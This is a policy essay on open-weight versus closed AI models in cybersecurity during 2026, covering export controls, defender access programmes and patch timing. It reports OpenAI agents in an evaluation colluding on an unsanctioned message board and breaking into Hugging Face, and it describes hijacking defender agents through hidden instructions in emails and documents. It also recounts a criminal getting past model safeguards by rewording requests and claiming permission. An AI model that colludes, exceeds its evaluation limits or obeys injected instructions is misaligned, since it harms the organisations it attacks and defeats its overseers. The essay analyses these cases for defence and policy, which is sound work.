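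A short list of attacks with open-weight models is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, as an example with invented percentages shows. If 5% of self-hosting attackers leave a server open and researchers find half of those servers, each recorded case represents 40 attackers. If a closed provider detects and reports 30% of the attackers on its service, each of its cases represents about three. The same number of attackers would therefore produce 12 times as many recorded cases on the closed service.

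The four groups CrowdStrike described allow a fairer comparison, because they left their servers open and researchers did not have to rely on a provider's records. The groups mostly used Claude, which is some evidence that attackers in mid-2026 still preferred a stronger closed model, even though they had to get past its safeguards. But the sample is small, and the GLM-5.3 weights came out only in the last week of the period CrowdStrike covered.

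The four groups' use of Claude also shows that a provider that can see misuse may not stop it in time. The groups found ways to run their campaigns autonomously for fairly long periods.

### The October disclosures

On 21 and 22 October 2026, software developers disclosed so many serious flaws that some commentators called the month "Black October". The best known were two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, together called PHP2Shell. Both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity and could let an attacker run code on a server. A leak forced the PHP developers to schedule emergency fixes, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

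GitLab, a platform where programmers store and build software, fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw affected versions going back 12 years, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

The best evidence suggests that closed models found the PHP flaws. *Octobre noir* (2026), Le Fil IA's AI-written French summary of the newsletter Latent Space, reports that OpenAI's models found them in August and that the discoverers kept them secret until the fix in October. The PHP Foundation said Claude Mythos had analysed the code earlier, presumably without finding these flaws. If so, a program can still contain serious flaws after a very capable model has checked it.

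Most of the wave consisted of disclosures rather than attacks. AI researcher Joshua Achiam reportedly noted that only about 4 of 16 major incidents had happened that week, and that researchers had found the others earlier. Le Fil IA also reports that newly catalogued flaws rose from about 4,000 a month in April to 15,000. That count rises when defenders search more, even if attackers do nothing new.

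Attackers used some of the flaws. Someone tried to break into the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, a widely used operating system. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) describes the GitLab flaw as exploited, while The Hacker News calls the event an attempt. CrowdStrike expected practical obstacles to limit immediate, widespread use of PHP2Shell.

There is no public evidence that open-weight models found the PHP or GitLab flaws, or that attackers used such models to exploit them. Vapor Panda's campaign with DeepSeek overlapped with the disclosures, but the group mostly relied on old mistakes. As Stanton (2026) pointed out in *What is ARTEX?*, there is also no evidence linking ARTEX to the mid-November outages at American banks, Microsoft and the aviation authority.

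### Lambert's reassessment

A few weeks before the October wave, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of ability and that little had visibly changed in the month since its weights came out. He was arguing against predictions such as podcast host Rob Wiblin's that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos.

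Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October, but said he was nervous about it. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains its software, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for that.

Lambert's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos is reasonable for short tasks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came close to April's Mythos Preview. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54.4%, well below Claude Mythos 5's 78.0%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on long simulated attacks, is a better test of Lambert's claim, but Moonshot published its weights only after he wrote the essay.

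A month without visible harm is also weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers need time to adopt a model and investigators need time to find and describe the attacks. CrowdStrike reported Vapor Panda's campaign within two weeks of its start, but its report on the four groups came out in late October and covered attacks from May to August. If investigators take equally long with attacks that used GLM-5.3 in September, some reports will not appear until early 2027.

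Lambert argues more carefully that a flaw alone does not harm anyone. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site and then make use of the files. Criminals already know how to do both, so these steps reduce the danger without removing it.

### The preparation window

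The preparation window is the time between a capability's appearance in closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones. Defenders have to do several things in that time. Someone must find a flaw, the software's maintainers must fix it and release the fix, and users must install it. The margin left at the end is:

`margin = lag − (find + fix + release + install)`

Suppose defenders get a new closed model on day 0 and use it to find a particular flaw, which takes 60 days. The maintainers write a fix in another 30 days. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Firefox fixes took a median of 19 days to reach a release. At that pace, the new version would be available on day 109.

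The table compares when three kinds of user would be protected with when an open-weight model catches up. The installation times are assumptions, although Anthropic notes that companies typically take many weeks or months.

| User | Time to install | Protected on | 4-month lag | 5-month lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser user with automatic updates | 3 days | day 112 | 8 days early | 38 days early | 128 days early |
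| Company that tests updates first | 60 days | day 169 | 49 days late | 19 days late | 71 days early |
| Hospital with specialised equipment | 180 days | day 289 | 169 days late | 139 days late | 49 days late |

With the recent lag of about five months, the browser user is safe and the company is slightly too late. Finding flaws faster would help the company, but the hospital would still be 79 days late even if flaws were found instantly. The hospital mainly needs to install updates faster, or to have some other protection for equipment it cannot update.

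Finding and fixing the PHP2Shell flaws took up a large part of such a window. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and its models reportedly found the flaws in August. Website owners could not begin installing the fix until it came out on 21 October, about three months after Sol's release.

Fixing a flaw in an open-source program can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new code and work out what was wrong. In the example, the fix might become public on day 90, but the company would not install it until day 169. For those 79 days, an attacker with the fix would need only a model that can turn the flaw into an exploit, not one that can discover it. ExploitBench tests this skill, and open-weight models improved at it a great deal during 2026. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has responded by issuing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

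Installing an update does not always remove every flaw either. After the attack on its server, Alpine Linux found that upgrading GitLab had left a flaw unfixed in Ruby, the programming language GitLab relies on. It rebuilt the server, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

### Basic security

Official advice concentrates on ordinary precautions. CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* reports that in September, FBI officials urged organisations to attend to the basics and install patches more often. Vapor Panda's campaign supports this advice. In one case, the group used keys from a 2022 copy of mail-server data because the victim had never replaced those keys. Replacing them would have made the old keys useless to any attacker, however capable the attacker's AI model.

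CrowdStrike recommends replacing old keys, limiting what cloud accounts can do and updating equipment that faces the internet. It also advises organisations to run monitoring software on internal servers as well as staff computers. Vapor Panda's operator had told the agents to look for machines without CrowdStrike's software. CrowdStrike sells monitoring software, but the operator's instruction is good evidence that gaps in monitoring matter.

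The FBI also wants organisations to contain AI-driven attacks automatically and to require a person's approval for payments, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Automatic containment is meant to counter the speed of these attacks. If staff take half an hour to respond to an alarm, an attacker who types 40 commands an hour runs 20 in that time, while ARTEX agents working at Vapor Panda's pace would run 750.

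Automatic containment can disconnect a machine that people need if the alarm is false. A hospital might let software lock a suspicious user account but require a person to approve disconnecting a patient monitor. Automatically delaying payments is easier to justify, because a short delay rarely does much harm and a transfer to a thief may be impossible to reverse.

The FBI published 102 internet addresses connected with ARTEX, along with technical signs of its use. Defenders can use these to detect attackers, but they are less useful against someone who rents a new server or modifies the software, which is easy to do because the code is open source.

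### Restricted models for vetted defenders

AI companies give selected defenders access to abilities they withhold from the public. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November for a small group of approved customers. The company trained it to be better at security work and to refuse fewer requests that could help both attackers and defenders, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

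| Programme | Company | What vetted users get |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | advanced work such as simulated attacks; GPT-6 Cyber |
| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | defensive work such as code review and incident investigation |
| Glasswing | Anthropic | abilities that public models might block |
| Fairwind | Google | Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails |

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of which were new. That was more than five times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited in a July study. The Linux exploits give full control of a machine to someone who already has ordinary access to it, so an attacker would first need another way in.

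These results show how valuable early access can be, but finding more flaws also creates more work for the people who write the fixes. If Linux maintainers could fix ten of the new flaws a day, the 588 would take them about two months, or 40% of a five-month window. A programme that finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them gains little extra time unless it also helps write and test the patches.

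Small organisations and independent maintainers are the most likely to miss out on early access. OpenAI plans to give GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers and is extending early tests of GPT-6 Astra to more organisations and individual researchers through Daybreak Blue. But defenders must first know about the programme, apply and pass the checks. In the earlier example, a maintainer who got access 60 days late would not protect browser users until day 172, three weeks after an open-weight model caught up.

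Defenders outside the United States also risk losing access to closed models suddenly and through no fault of their own. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models worldwide, according to BleepingComputer's *US Gov asks Anthropic to ban 'foreign national' access to Fable, Mythos*. Anthropic has since released newer models.

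People outside these programmes still benefit when a member finds a flaw in software that outsiders use and the maintainers fix it. But the programmes don't help them find flaws in their own custom software or investigate break-ins on their own networks.

### Hugging Face and the case for open tools

Hugging Face needed that second kind of help in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

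Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in after its attempt with closed models failed, probably because the attack material triggered their safeguards. Hugging Face could run GLM-5.2 itself, so it did not have to persuade a provider that it was the victim.

Closed services might have handled the same request if Hugging Face had already belonged to an access programme such as Daybreak Blue, which covers incident investigations. But many organisations don't know they will need such access until an attack has begun, and by then they may not have time to apply.

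Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He concludes that companies should not publish the weights of models with dangerous abilities.

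Delangue is right that defenders can share and adapt an open tool without each seeking permission. Tests of GLM-5.2 give him some support. Axios reported that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, and that it cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for flaws in code.

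Papadatos has the stronger argument about speed. Sharing a model does not give a hospital the staff to run it or the freedom to shut down equipment for an update. An attacker can also use a new model the day it is released and choose the weakest target, while defenders have to protect every target.

The Hugging Face case mostly shows that an open-weight model can help investigate an attack, so it does not settle the disagreement. GLM-5.2 helped even though it was poor at building exploits and stalled partway through long simulated attacks. Defenders may therefore get much of the benefit from open models that are less dangerous than the best ones. Stronger models would help defenders more in searching for flaws, but they would also help attackers do the same.

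### When attackers hijack the defender's agent

A defender who uses an AI agent also gives attackers a new target. An agent that investigates a break-in has to read emails, documents and records that the attacker may have written. The attacker can hide an instruction in them, such as a request to send a file to an outside address. The agent receives its user's instructions and the attacker's text in the same transcript, and it may obey the attacker's. Security researchers call this agent hijacking.

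CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with artificial emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid attacks in each kind of data and tried to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. For each combination of model, task and kind of data, it used a separate set of trials to pick the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks, then measured how often that attack worked.

None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. Developers can train their models to resist public attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that keeps inventing and testing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

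The second test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it covered only one malicious task, one kind of data and five runs. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the American models had system-level safeguards. A company that installs its own filters might narrow the difference.

Open weights make tailored attacks easier to prepare. An attacker who knows that a company uses GLM-5.2 can download the same model and try thousands of hidden instructions in private before sending the one that works best. With a closed model, the attacker would have to test them on the provider's service, where the provider might notice. A defender can make this preparation less useful by changing the model's instructions or adding filters that the attacker cannot copy.

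The defender can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. An agent that only reads copies of the records on an isolated machine cannot send them anywhere, even if it follows the attacker's instructions. If an agent needs to lock accounts or change settings, a person can approve each action, though this sacrifices some of the speed that made the agent useful.

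## What governments can control

Defenders can patch their software and limit what their own agents do, but they can't control which models attackers can get. Governments have some influence over this. They can act on the chips used in training, access to closed models, the decision to publish weights, the sites that distribute them, the companies that host them, and the attackers themselves. The United States has rules or orders covering several of these. But the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models are in China, where American and European rules are hard to enforce.

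### Training chips

The United States has authority over many of the best AI chips because American companies design them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Sellers must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, have the chips independently tested there, and check who will use them, including remotely.

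Chinese companies can also use chips abroad. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. But a subsidiary that rents time on someone else's chips imports nothing. The Bureau announced a rule against such rentals in November (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

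Under the new rule, a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster.

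Much depends on what BIS counts as significant. Training GLM-5 took about 7 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb. An H200 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision and might sustain 40% of that, so 1,000 of them would take about 200 days. Renting them at Spheron's November spot price would cost about $16 million. That is a modest cluster for a large cloud company, and a developer could try to split the work between several data centres or hide its ownership behind another company.

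Developers can also smuggle chips, train more efficiently or switch to Chinese hardware. Z.ai has prepared for such a switch by adapting GLM-5 to seven Chinese platforms. It is also difficult to establish that a developer broke the rules. When a White House official said in July that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

Chip controls can therefore slow the development of the next model, though nobody has measured well by how much. They don't stop anyone from running models that are already published. An attacker needs eight B300 chips to run K3, far too few to fall under a rule aimed at training clusters.

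### Access to closed models

A company that runs a closed model decides who may use it, and the US government can sometimes overrule that decision. In June it used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, as Martin reports. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, probably because it could not reliably check each user's nationality.

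The order kept foreign attackers away from Mythos for a time, but it also cut off foreign defenders. It may have made Mythos's outputs harder to copy as well. About four and a half months later, Moonshot launched a model that matched Mythos 5, though it might have done so sooner if it could have collected Mythos's outputs. Such restrictions are also easy to get around if a provider checks only the account holder, because someone with permission can pass on requests from someone without it.

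Governments can also influence closed models informally. In December, Anthropic announced that it would stop Claude from helping anyone with code-breaking research. According to Martin, this followed reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had pressured AI companies.

The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction (section 734.7). The government can therefore use export law to keep Mythos from foreigners, but it would have much more trouble using that law to keep them from getting an American model whose weights were already public.

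### The American review of new models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

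A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It can also work with the government to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or approval for developing, publishing or distributing a model.

The order does not mention open weights, so its text would allow an open-weight developer to take part. But according to people briefed on the more detailed framework that officials finished in August, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), that framework excludes open-weight models by defining a covered model as closed-source. They said it also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. These accounts are the best public evidence of what the framework contains, because the White House had not published it by 10 September, as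 CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The extension would not necessarily affect Moonshot or Z.ai, because taking part is voluntary. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the consultancy Monument Advocacy, said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

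Including open models in the review could still be useful for American releases, such as Nvidia's. A review is most valuable when the developer cannot withdraw the model after release, so exempting open models makes little sense on security grounds. The better argument for the exemption is that American open models are not currently the most dangerous, and a review might make it harder for them to compete with Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems more worried about a few closed companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition.

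A voluntary review also has gaps for closed models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also suggests that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's model might affect companies' willingness to cooperate. A company may reasonably fear that if it shows the government a dangerous ability in its model, it will lose the right to sell it.

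In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a separate White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitment is also voluntary, and no Chinese company signed it.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has more direct authority over Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek than any other government does. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, app or programming interface.

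The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The exemption probably covers K3 and GLM-5.3, whose weights were public before the draft appeared. The draft proposes simplified licensing for new open-source exports, which suggests that a company might need some form of permission before it first publishes a model abroad. If so, the Chinese government could refuse permission before the weights become public, which is the only time a refusal could keep them private.

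Most AI technology would stay freely exportable under the draft, so the ministry might refuse few releases, although preventing misuse is one of the draft's stated aims. Chinese officials have also reportedly consulted on restricting the release of weights. Neither the draft nor the consultations stopped the strongest release of the year, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published about three weeks after the draft appeared.

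Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the ministry continued to exempt papers, a developer could avoid a strict version of the controls by publishing a detailed paper instead of weights. Another organisation would then have to train the model itself, which is much harder than downloading it. A developer could also move staff and computing to another country, though the government might treat that as an export too.

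### The European Union's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Offering a model as a free download can count as supplying it if the developer does so as part of a commercial activity. Article 53(2) excuses open-source developers from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it.

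GLM-5.2's MIT licence should meet that condition. The Kimi K3 License probably does not, because larger hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that impose such commercial terms or limit use above a certain scale.

The exemption has limited effect on security, because the two duties it waives mostly concern paperwork and it does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the Act's introductory text, the risks to consider include offensive hacking, and compliance may be harder to ensure after an open-source release.

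Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. By the same rule of thumb as before, GLM-5's main training used about 30% less than that. Later training may have taken GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 past the threshold, but Z.ai has not published the totals. K3 uses more parameters per token and would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot trained K3 on as much text as Z.ai used for GLM-5, the training took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

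The threshold is based on computation, so an efficient model can stay below it and still be good at hacking. The Commission can also classify a model as systemic because of its capabilities, and GLM-5.3's exploit scores would be a reasonable basis for doing so. It can then ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

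| | US review framework | China's draft controls | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | voluntary | binding once final | binding |
| New open-weight models | excluded | simplified licensing | covered, with fewer duties unless the risk is systemic |
| Moonshot and Z.ai | outside it | under its authority | covered if they supply the model in the EU |
| Power over a release | none | could refuse a licence | can request restriction or withdrawal |

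A Chinese company with no European offices or customers may ignore a fine under the EU AI Act. A developer can also exclude EU users in its licence, but they can still download the model. A developer that obeys an order to withdraw a model can remove only its own copy. The Act could still influence Moonshot and Z.ai if they want European business, particularly if the Commission acts before they publish the weights.

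### Download sites and hosting companies

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, is an American company, so the US government could try to make it remove a model. The US has no general ban on distributing Chinese weights, and one might face a constitutional challenge because American courts have given computer code some protection as speech. Even if Hugging Face removed a model, users could get the same file from a Chinese site or from each other. The hacking tool ARTEX spread this way after its developer removed it from GitHub, and model weights, though larger, are no harder to copy.

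Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that K3 set off an argument in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models. According to Axios, the administration has considered several measures, including issuing an official advisory against use of the models and adding their developers to the Entity List. American companies need a licence to supply controlled goods and technology to foreign companies on that list.

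In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a US government panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Putting a developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List can make it harder for the developer to buy chips and may frighten off its American partners, but it does not remove models that people have already downloaded. Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access to the developer's models without a licence, which Z.ai's experience makes doubtful. The department listed the company, then known as Zhipu AI, in January 2025. It later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

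The US government has more power over American companies that run the models for customers. Axios reported that in 2025 the government considered an order that would have let these companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. That description leaves unclear whether a host would have to pay if a customer used the model to attack someone else.

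A broad liability rule could give hosts a strong reason to check customers and look for attacks. This would affect many attackers, because hosting is the cheapest option for a small operation. But a host that cannot guarantee a model's security may stop offering it, and then legitimate customers lose access too. Attackers could switch to a foreign host or rent chips and run the model themselves. A rule that required monitoring without making the host pay for every breach would probably drive away fewer customers.

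### The attacker

Breaking into a computer is illegal whichever model the attacker uses. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to access computers illegally, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. Prosecutors don't have to decide whether a model is dangerous, and they can act after its weights are public, but they have to identify the attacker and find a country willing to make the arrest. State-backed groups such as Vapor Panda have little reason to fear prosecution in the United States.

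Police can also seize the servers that criminals use. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes how Operation Endgame, an international police campaign, took down 106 servers and domains in June. Dutch police also removed malicious code from 14,971 websites.

Criminal services often return after police disrupt them. Police disrupted Bumblebee in May 2024, and it was back by October. SystemBC returned within three months and DanaBot within six. Uren still argues that disrupting them is worthwhile, because criminals have to rebuild their tools, trust each other less and become more careful about whom they sell to. By the same reasoning, police action against attackers who use open-weight models could reduce harm even if it cannot remove the models.

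### Withholding dangerous abilities

Some researchers think developers should not publish the weights of models that are very good at hacking. Their best argument is that a developer cannot take back published weights, but one that waits can still publish them later if the model turns out to be safe enough. In the meantime, the developer can let defenders use the model through a service.

An American rule of this kind would currently achieve little, because it would cover American open-weight developers while leaving K3.1 Pro available. It might even push customers towards Chinese models. To be effective, the rule would also have to bind Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which in practice requires the Chinese government's cooperation. The Chinese government has some reason to cooperate, since Chinese hospitals and companies use much of the same vulnerable software as American ones, but it may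 also value the influence that China's open models bring.

The usual international arrangements would not help much. The Congressional Research Service compares advanced AI to the civilian and military technologies covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between exporting countries. China is not a member, and the arrangement generally exempts technology in the public domain.

The case for withholding is much stronger if developers do it together. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash slightly outscored K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own exploit test, so withholding K3.1 Pro alone might not have delayed that ability. It might still have delayed the ability to carry out long attacks, because K3.1 Pro was the first open model to match Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

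Even a short common delay could help some defenders. In the earlier example of the preparation window, a company that tests updates before installing them is 19 days late when open models are five months behind. An extra month would put it 11 days ahead. The hospital with specialised equipment would need more than four extra months. A rule that delayed releases by a fixed number of weeks would therefore mainly help organisations that already install updates fairly quickly, unless others used the time to catch up.

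### Whether open models make the Mythos debate moot

Uren argued in June, on the legal and security site Lawfare, that open-weight models had made restrictions on Mythos pointless. Expert users could already do a lot with weaker open models, and vulnerability researchers were getting better at using them. He called trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and expected that everyone would eventually have a model like Mythos on a desktop computer.

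His main example was a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Security researchers at OALABS found that the man often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the details. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the man worded his request less aggressively and said he had permission, and the model kept helping.

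This is strong evidence that a fairly unskilled criminal could get a lot of help from closed models despite their safeguards. It is weaker evidence about open models, because the man did not use one. Uren thought the man could have achieved the same automation with Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, which is plausible but untested. The case also did not involve Mythos, so it cannot show whether restricting a much stronger model would have prevented attacks that Opus 4.5 could not manage.

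Later events support part of Uren's prediction. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 within months. Its developer, Moonshot, is in Beijing, so no restriction on Anthropic could have kept K3.1 Pro private. The model still needs a server rather than a desktop computer, but this matters little to many attackers because they can use a hosted service.

A restriction that lasts only a few months is still useful if defenders act during that time. When Uren wrote, the open models he discussed were worse than the closed ones at finding and exploiting flaws. By the time K3.1 Pro arrived, OpenAI had stronger closed models, which raised the same question of whether a temporary restriction would be useful. Moonshot's success is a good reason to stop restricting abilities that K3.1 Pro already offers, but not to give everyone GPT-6.2 Astra, which can break into a network that K3.1 Pro cannot.

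Uren's argument does count heavily against restrictions that seriously harm legitimate users. The June order deprived those users of a security tool, and the harm grows with every month of restriction. Programmes that give vetted defenders early access preserve most of the delay for attackers and do less harm, as long as they admit enough defenders abroad.

### Judging a release by the risk it adds

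Another approach is to assess a release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing open models, closed services, search engines and human skill. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a version that also takes account of existing defences and how easily people could defend against the new risk.

Judging a model by what it adds to the tools attackers already have avoids blocking it merely because it could help a criminal, as almost any useful programming model could. If an American company released an open model no better than GLM-5.3, it would give American customers an alternative and add little to what attackers can do. The approach also accounts for the leading open models being foreign, since attackers already have access to them.

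The Biden administration used similar reasoning in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025. The rule controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Marginal risk is easy to underestimate if the comparison ignores time. Even if another developer will soon publish an equal model, an early release gives attackers the ability sooner. A rough estimate is:

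`added harm = extra harm per month × months until an equal model is available`

Suppose a release would cause an extra $10 million of damage a month until an equal open-weight model would have appeared anyway. The release adds about $5 million of damage if that model was two weeks away, and $60 million if it was six months away. Nobody can estimate these sums precisely, but the leading developer deserves closer scrutiny than one that is catching up, because its releases add damage for longer. In late 2026 the leading open-weight developer was Chinese, so an American regulator applying this test to American developers would mostly approve their releases.

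The baseline for comparison can also drift, as Moonshot's did when it judged K3.1 Pro against V4.1-Flash. If a regulator approved every model that scored at most five percentage points above the best open model on Moonshot's exploit test, ten releases that each looked like a small step could raise the score from K3's 33.3% to more than 81%. A regulator could limit this by also comparing new models with the best open model from a fixed earlier date, or by asking whether defences had improved since the previous release.

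Judging a release by its marginal risk is therefore better than banning models based on size or computation, provided the regulator counts both the time and the accumulated change. This also requires testing the model before its weights are released. The British and American agencies did an initial evaluation of K3 in a week, but they had no power to delay its release.

### Putting resilience first

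Governments can also concentrate on making software and networks harder to attack. Uren reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. The argument for this is that a patch protects its user whether the attacker has K3.1 Pro, a jailbroken closed model or no AI at all. A government can also require better security in its own agencies without help from Beijing.

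Executive Order 14409 does more about cyber defence than about open models. It gave federal agencies 30 days to prioritise the defence of their networks and to improve access to security tools for state and local authorities and for critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also ordered the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software flaws, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the release of patches.

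Coordination could save a lot of work. If five companies scan the same program with similar models, its maintainers may receive five reports of each flaw and have to work out that they are duplicates. A clearinghouse can combine duplicate reports and send the most urgent first, ideally with a fix. OpenAI has started Patch the Planet, a similar effort for open-source software, with the security firm Trail of Bits.

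Funding for the clearinghouse is less certain. The order relies on existing funds, and the Treasury did not specifically request any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. A central list of unpatched flaws would also attract thieves, because stealing it would spare them the work of finding the flaws themselves.

Resilience is the position that depends least on where open models come from, but it depends heavily on having enough time. Hospitals cannot replace old equipment in the few months before an open model catches up with closed ones, and a small utility may have nobody to install a new tool. Even a modest delay is therefore worthwhile if it is cheap, especially when a government uses it to fix flaws that closed models have already found. For abilities that are already public, such as K3.1 Pro's, money is better spent on patches and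 staff than on trying to remove the weights from circulation.
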